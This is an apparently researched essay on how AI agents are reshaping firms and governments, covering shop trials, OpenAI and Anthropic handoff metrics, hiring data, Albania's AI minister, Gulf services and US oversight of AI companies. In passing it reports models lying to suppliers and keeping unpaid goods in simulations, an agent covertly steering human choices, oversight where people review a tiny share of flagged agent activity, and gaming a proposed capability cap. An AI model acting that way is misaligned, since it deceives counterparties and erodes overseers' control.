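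People also pick up bad habits from colleagues, so a firm of AI agents differs from a human firm only in degree. But human staff usually vary, and a fraud in the accounts department may come to light because one bookkeeper is unusually stubborn. A firm staffed by copies of one model would have less of that variety. Its owner could mix models, but would then lose some of the ease with which copies understand each other. The experiments suggest that the principal-agent problem would persist in such a firm, at least with today's models, and could spread faster than in a human one. Better training might change this.

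### Missing owners, rivals and laws

The business trials differ from real firms in ways that could make AI look worse or better than it is. An owner who needed the money would probably have told Mona to buy pastries, or closed the café. Andon Labs wants to know what happens if nobody steps in, so the losses may exaggerate how badly a business would do with AI managers and an attentive owner. But the founders say they monitor every interaction, and they intervened to get a persistently late worker dismissed. A company that ran hundreds of shops to make money would watch each one less closely.

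The law also hardly applies to the agents themselves. Stan explains that Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in Luna's shop and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the trial can't show how employees, courts or tax officials would deal with an AI employer, which the company form proposed in Delaware might allow. In the simulations, a model that keeps goods it has not paid for faces no lawsuit and ends the year richer, whereas a real business would lose the supplier and perhaps face a court claim.

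Competition matters because Patel's case for automated firms depends partly on selection, in which the weaker firms fail. The average result of a first attempt is therefore a poor guide to how the survivors of several rounds would perform. A trial with one shop and one café can't show selection, and fifteen businesses that ran for 77 hours had little time for it. Selection would also favour whatever makes money, which in the vending simulations included lying to suppliers.

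The simplest gap is that there was no similar shop run by a person to compare with Luna's, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to the AI. Luna's $100,000 would cover the rent for about 13 months with nothing left for stock or wages, and plenty of people have lost money on gift shops in expensive neighbourhoods. Researchers could open ten pairs of shops, with the same budget and rent in each pair, and have people manage one shop and agents the other. At San Francisco rents, the twenty leases would cost about $1.8 million a year, which is very little for the companies that sell the models.

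## How firms are changing now

Unlike the trial shops, ordinary companies have rivals, owners who need the money, and records from before they used AI. Studying them can show which jobs a company hands to AI first and whether its structure then changes, but not how a fully automated firm would work, because people still run these companies. AI companies have gone furthest in using AI, partly because their staff get the best models first.

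### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, says the ratio was 5.7 by November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen.

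An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and OpenAI counts every agent, including those that other agents start. A ratio of 5.7 means that agents run for about 46 hours for each eight-hour human workday, which two agents could do by running day and night. The ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. If an agent takes three hours over a job that a person could do in one, all three hours count, even if the agent fails. A faster model that did the same work in half the time would halve the ratio.

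Success rates give a better idea of results. In October, agents completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March. The rate varied greatly by kind of work. OpenAI reports 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. METR's estimate of a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic also suggests that progress speeds up much less than running time increases, although METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Globaia's summary.

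Some changes at OpenAI affect how its teams depend on one another. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell this year, and one team has stopped. Staff also do more work outside their specialism. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), over a quarter of what employees in business functions did with Codex, the company's coding agent, was engineering or coding. If AI supplied the skill each lacks, the coder and the writer in Imas and colleagues' example would have less reason to join the same firm.

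OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. For a team of ten, that means valuing six people with agents at least as highly as ten without them. But the trade was hypothetical, and the human time that OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, through both new hires and transfers from other work.

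In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates how much responsibility AI takes in the company's research and development work, using a six-step scale devised by Epoch AI. At the fourth step, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth, where AI "leads", it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At the top step AI needs no human involvement, and Anthropic found no work of that kind. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, said that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

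The rise from 1 to 26 per cent probably exaggerates how abruptly things changed. On a scale with steps, the figure stays the same while AI improves within a step, then jumps when many tasks reach the next step together.

### Who still decides

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean AI companies passing their own research and development to AI agents. They divide this work into doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions. The companies have handed over most of the first part, and Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. They are also quickly handing over review, so that AI checks most of what other AI produces. They have delegated decisions the least. People still set the main research directions, and senior staff approve the largest training runs and new model releases.

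Firms are under pressure to go further because agents spend so much time waiting for people. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions are idle around 80 per cent of the time, until a person responds. If that is typical, removing the wait would make a session five times as fast, whereas infinitely fast AI would shorten it by only a fifth. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for a person was setting the direction.

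Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, after which no humans would direct or approve the work. That goes beyond OpenAI's published goal for March 2028, an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

Customers divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions, and the sample left out automated use, where people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

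Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. People at a company could therefore formally approve every decision while its AI agents in effect made the choices. The human directors in *Looking back from 2041* are in much the same position.

The division between work and decisions fits Catalini and colleagues' "sandwich", with people above and below the agents. It also fits Farach's assumption that some decisions will always take up a manager's time, but whether that assumption holds depends on why people still make those decisions. If people make them because AI has poor judgement, Farach's limit on how many workers a manager can supervise will disappear as AI improves. If laws or cautious boards keep people in the role, the limit could last much longer.

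### How far to trust the companies' figures

OpenAI and Anthropic are measuring the usefulness of tools they sell. Two days after OpenAI published the 3.1 figure, its finance chief repeated it to show customers what they could gain (Friar 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). But both companies have reasons to make AI look less independent than it is, since governments are considering how to regulate AI that builds its successors. They have also published unflattering results, such as the 25 per cent success rate on code for running models.

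Staff surveys are probably the weakest evidence. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in its February risk report and judged that it provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR had reason to be cautious, because in its early 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

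Even with an accurate figure for staff productivity, it is hard to estimate how much faster progress becomes. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with its Mythos model, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a rough guess that people working about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to double speed, and the paper gives this as a reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

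Anthropic's 26 per cent figure has a similar weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The direction of change at both companies is fairly clear, because several different measures agree on it, but the size of the change is much less certain.

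### Fewer layers of management

Outside the AI companies, the best evidence on company structure comes from employees' online CVs. The economists Michael Ewens and Xavier Giroud (2025) used 16 million of them to estimate the hierarchies of more than 3,100 American public companies, which had about ten layers on average. Farach cites their finding that companies cut layers after adopting AI.

Tania Babina and colleagues (2023) combined CVs with job adverts from the 2010s. Companies that invested more in AI ended up with a larger share of junior staff and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. The shifts were small, around a percentage point or two for a large increase in AI investment. AI in those years mostly meant software that made predictions, for example about demand or fraud. Like Ewens and Giroud's study, this one appeared too early to show much about agents that can work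 for hours unsupervised.

Companies were removing layers of management long before ChatGPT. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf (2006) studied about 300 large American firms and found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from four to seven between 1986 and 1999. Meta announced in March 2023 that it would remove several layers of management, only four months after ChatGPT's release. It had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates were making investors less patient. A company under pressure to cut costs may remove managers and buy AI at the same time, and a researcher comparing it with other firms could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI caused the cuts.

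### Small start-ups and junior staff

At Anthropic's developer conference in May, chief executive Dario Amodei repeated a prediction that a one-person company worth a billion dollars would appear in 2026. He said that two-person companies built with AI had already passed that value (InfoQ, 2026). A valuation reflects what investors hope a company will earn, so it's weak evidence that two people can run a billion-dollar business.

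Broader figures also suggest that start-ups are getting smaller. Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, found that solo founders started about 36 per cent of new companies on its platform in the first half of 2025, up from about 24 per cent in 2019. But new American businesses had been getting smaller for decades. In 2011 the Kauffman Foundation, which studies entrepreneurship, found that they opened with an average of 4.9 jobs, down from 7.5 in the 1990s. AI may be speeding up a trend that had other causes.

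The effect of generative AI on firms seems most visible in junior hiring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied payroll records for millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to those in less exposed jobs, even after allowing for changes that affected a whole company. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline.

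Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) looked at 285,000 American firms, using job adverts to identify those that were hiring people to introduce generative AI. Junior employment at these firms fell by a little under 10 per cent relative to other firms within a year and a half, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Firms that advertise such posts may differ in other ways, such as having over-hired earlier.

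Other evidence shows smaller effects or none. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 2 per cent by the end of 2024. Anthropic's study of jobs with heavy AI use, described by The Decoder, found no rise in unemployment but early warning signs among young workers. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that British and American employment statistics showed little sign of an effect from AI, and that adverts for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising. However, official statistics lag by months, and AI agents improved a great deal during 2026.

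The results on juniors conflict with the earlier finding that AI raised the junior share of a company's staff. One explanation is that prediction software replaced some of what managers knew, while language models do the drafting and simple coding that companies used to give to beginners. If so, a company could have fewer managers and fewer juniors at once, and would then have trouble finding experienced staff in ten years. Catalini and colleagues fear this shortage of good human checkers.

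### Other companies are far behind

Surveys give very different figures for AI use. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes was under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 and about 10 per cent two years later. It rose to about 18 per cent by early 2026, after the bureau widened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function.

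*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70 per cent of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and over 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent.

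Agents are even less widespread. The Decoder reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions taken by agents that companies had built on Anthropic's models, while customer service, sales and finance each accounted for much less. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that most users of Claude Code ran only one or two agents at a time. Jellyfish sells software for managing engineering teams, so its data probably come from companies keener on such tools than most.

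Cost explains part of the difference. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, a customer would spend about $550,000 per employee over a year of 230 working days, which few jobs could justify. OpenAI pays only what its computers cost to run, and its researchers mostly write software, which they can often test automatically. Hospitals and building firms have neither advantage. A company may also have to rearrange its work before it benefits from AI, as factories did with electric motors. New companies can skip that step, so the structure of recent start-ups may be a better guide to the future than that of the average firm.

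### Forecasts that fit so far

The forecasts of flatter firms and smaller teams have been reasonably accurate so far, but they don't help much in choosing between theories because nearly every economic model of AI and the firm predicts these changes. Only a later jump in firm size would favour the theory of Imas and colleagues over that of Catalini and colleagues.

Neither Patel's fully automated firm nor the giant AI firm that supplies a whole market has appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, with thousands of copied AI workers, but people direct those workers and both companies still employ many staff. The absence of such firms is weak evidence against the forecasts, which apply only if AI coordinates better than people, and agents can't yet do that reliably.

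Forecasts for the next few years differ sharply. Executives in four countries expect AI to cut their workforces by 0.7 per cent over three years, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. Both could be right only if most companies take years to adopt what AI companies have built, or if AI creates nearly as many jobs as it replaces.

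## How governments are changing now

Governments are starting to use AI in their own offices, and some are trying to control the companies that build it. Governments' own use of AI is an early test of Hammond's forecast that ministries will adopt it too slowly to keep up with the rest of society. So far they have made many announcements but built far fewer working systems, and most of the published results come from the governments themselves.

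### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot called Diella to his cabinet. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would award all public tenders in which the government hires private companies, and that Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Until then Diella had helped people use the government's website for public services.

A year later, it was still unclear what Diella did in public tenders. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Diella has no staff or budget, and the government never named anyone who would be legally responsible for its decisions. The head of the procurement agency told Balkan journalists that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. The main opposition party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be accountable for Diella's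 decisions.

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The kickbacks allegedly included cash hidden in wine boxes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. Nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella in the scheme. But people still build the software and set its rules, and they can be bribed. If one system handled every tender, a criminal would have fewer people to bribe, but each of them would have influence over many more tenders.

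Rama has since scaled back the plan. In a November speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Albania was ready to start building a new procurement system. People would make the decisions, while AI would assess risks, help write tender documents and collect bidders' paperwork from more than 40 public registers. Bidders will be able to check the process by hand. Rama called this a change from the original idea, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by next autumn.

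Rama also said that the share of procurement procedures without open competition fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. If that is right, Albania made most of this improvement through ordinary reforms, before it used AI in tenders.

### Services run by agents in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is investing $3.5 billion in a plan to have the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, according to Rashid's *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (2026). Its public services platform, TAMM, already renews some licences and medical appointments before anyone requests it. AI processes 95 per cent of TAMM's requests, according to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. In July the emirate of Ajman used an AI agent to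 renew a trade licence, which it called a first for the UAE.

The UAE's federal government is more ambitious and aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The strategy its cabinet approved in November also aims to halve the time government operations take. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 companies and other partners have joined so far. Mira, the assistant the public is supposed to use for federal services, will not be available until March 2027.

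A target for the number of autonomous services can be easier to meet than it sounds. Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days. But 13 of the 16 rely on the same framework for matching payments to accounts, so most of the total may reflect a single improvement.

Abu Dhabi's reported results from TAMM, its government services platform, are impressive but hard to check. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s AI service Tamm to be made available to international governments* (2026), TAMM has cut the cost of delivering services by 30 per cent, and customer satisfaction has risen from 78 to 94.5 per cent since the government added AI. Residents have avoided 37 million visits to government offices and saved an estimated 54 million hours. That is about an hour and a half per visit, so officials may have multiplied the number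 of visits by an assumed length. Many of those visits might have moved online without AI, since TAMM dates from 2005. The government is now trying to sell the platform to other countries, so it has a reason to present the results favourably.

Abu Dhabi's newest project uses AI to apply regulations. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative* reports that officials convert written rules into a form software can check. When someone applies for a permit, the system compares the application with the rules and links its answer to the relevant clause. That link could make a refusal easier to challenge than one from an official who gives no reason. The system could also help departments find rules that contradict each other. One pilot, for food imports, is in use.

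The government has ruled out autonomous decisions that materially affect people's rights or their access to essential services. It says officials remain responsible for final decisions, but also that the system can process routine cases on its own 24 hours a day, so it is unclear how closely anyone will check routine approvals. Nobody has published the pilot's error rate, which would be more useful to know than the promised cut in waiting times from days to minutes.

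In a British government trial, 20,000 officials estimated that AI saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a working day. The head of TAMM cites the 26-minute figure in Gulf News' *Once his father's file-carrier, now the TAMM chief*. Staff in a smaller trial at Britain's Department for Business and Trade also reported saving time, but the department found no good evidence that they became more productive.

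### Drafting laws with AI

Legislators are taking up AI quickly, often without official tools, and some members and staff use their own unapproved ones. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, which suggest that 88 per cent of parliaments use AI.

Kazakhstan's parliament has used AI to draft an entire bill on children's online safety. It trained a legal model on more than 800,000 legal acts, and the resulting bill contains over 120 amendments, according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*. Members of parliament and outside lawyers revised the text, which has now gone to the government for review. The Canadian province of Alberta used AI to write the first draft of a law on whisky. The minister responsible thought the law was a suitable test because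 no lives were at stake, according to Mondaq's *Distilled Law, Part 2*.

AI may be adding to the work of the lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives. Staff and outside groups now send drafts written with AI to the House's Office of Legislative Counsel, which turns members' ideas into legal text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report in which an anonymous person who has advised the office says that fixing these drafts takes longer than writing them from scratch. That is one person's impression, but the office was already under strain. It prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three for every one that members introduced. It has hired many more lawyers since 2019, but their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will also run short of experienced people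 to check work.

The US Department of Transportation wants to use AI to write safety regulations. In January ProPublica reported that the department's top lawyer expected Google's Gemini to produce a draft rule in 20 minutes, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." The department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. It had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a law journal essay, argues that the administration is undermining its own efforts by cutting the civil service while trying to do more with it. AI might make up for some of the lost staff, but the department has fewer experts left to notice when a draft is wrong.

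### Washington and the AI companies

The US government has become much more forceful with AI companies. Its first clash this year was with Anthropic, which did not want the Pentagon to use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another that lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

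On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. It directed security agencies to build a classified test of how well a model can hack, and to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that one section explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway without authority from an existing or new statute.

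Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had acted on a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way round the model's safeguards, and not on any formal test. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also questions the legal basis, calling export-control law a strained fit, partly because Trump's own officials had scrapped the rule that would have covered AI models in 2025.

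In late June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small, government-vetted group, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it would stop a company from sharing a model with a foreign government.

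This description fits the events of June, when two leading companies changed what they released because the government wanted them to. But an ordinary licence has published conditions and a company can appeal a refusal, whereas these companies face the government's veto without those protections. Two cases don't show how often the government would use its power, although an official on the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force" has said it would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that no one knows which agency judges whether companies have kept their promises. Cato is libertarian and Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, so their shared criticism is more persuasive because they usually disagree about regulation.

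### Assessors and limits that companies accept

AI companies have begun to let outside organisations examine them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

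METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner, who works for the government and can give banks legally binding orders. METR can publish a warning, but only the company or the government could act on it.

Inside access matters because people see little of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50. They want a federal AI centre to set a minimum standard for what companies report about handing their research over to AI. Their employer, Apollo Research, is one of OpenAI's new assessors, so it knows the problem well but could gain from more demand for its work.

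On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

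Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate and published the company's own figures, but he argued that companies could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. The measure would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A model can get much better at using tools this way without getting better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its agents became far more capable. Even a good measure would bind only the companies that signed up, unless governments enforced it.

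### China and the United Arab Emirates

China controls AI companies more openly and more systematically. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. These rules mainly cover what a model tells people, including about politics, whereas Washington's framework concentrates on hacking. The Chinese government also wants to use AI itself. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that has government as one of its six main areas and aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

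A rival state may be more willing to negotiate than this record suggests. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Such talks would be very important for any limits on AI, because companies in one country would be reluctant to accept limits that companies elsewhere did not face.

The UAE relies on foreign companies for some of its most important AI. Abu Dhabi's rule-checking system uses OpenAI's GPT models on computers in the UAE, and a local company has signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Running the models there protects the data but does not guarantee access to the next model. In June the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models overnight,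 and it could do the same to a government whose permits depend on an American system. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats this as a problem for any country that wants control over its own AI. The UAE also needs American chips, and the US restricts their export. Having 17 partners would help the UAE replace one supplier, but not if the US government blocked every American one.

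### Are companies becoming like states?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that large technology companies had become powers in their own right because they make and enforce the rules in digital spaces that governments barely control. He called this a "technopolar" world. The opposite view is that governments are turning AI companies into instruments of national power.

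The events of June are the best evidence for the second reading. Anthropic withdrew its most valuable products, and OpenAI let the government decide who got its new models first, although Congress had passed no law requiring either. China's registration rules also support this reading. But the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because by 1 May it had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies on its classified systems. If one company were far ahead, as in *AI 2027*, cutting it off could hurt the army more than the company.

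Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives Bremmer some support, since a private company tried to limit how a state wages war and monitors its citizens. The company lost the government's business but kept the limits. The proposal to cap AI's abilities goes further, because governments normally decide which technologies are too dangerous. The companies also choose their own assessors and can redact what the assessors publish. Abu Dhabi's deal is weaker evidence, because a government that buys software to apply its rules still writes the rules, at least while its officials understand what the software does.

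Both readings partly fit the United States, where the government can stop a model but depends heavily on the companies and their assessors to find out whether it is dangerous. Congress could change that by giving an agency the legal power and staff to inspect models itself. In 2025 Bremmer described a growing fusion of technology companies and the state. An unpublished framework makes this fusion easier, because a president can reward friendly companies without explaining why, which gives them a reason to stay friendly. Davidson and colleagues' warnings about coups would then apply to the government and the companies together.
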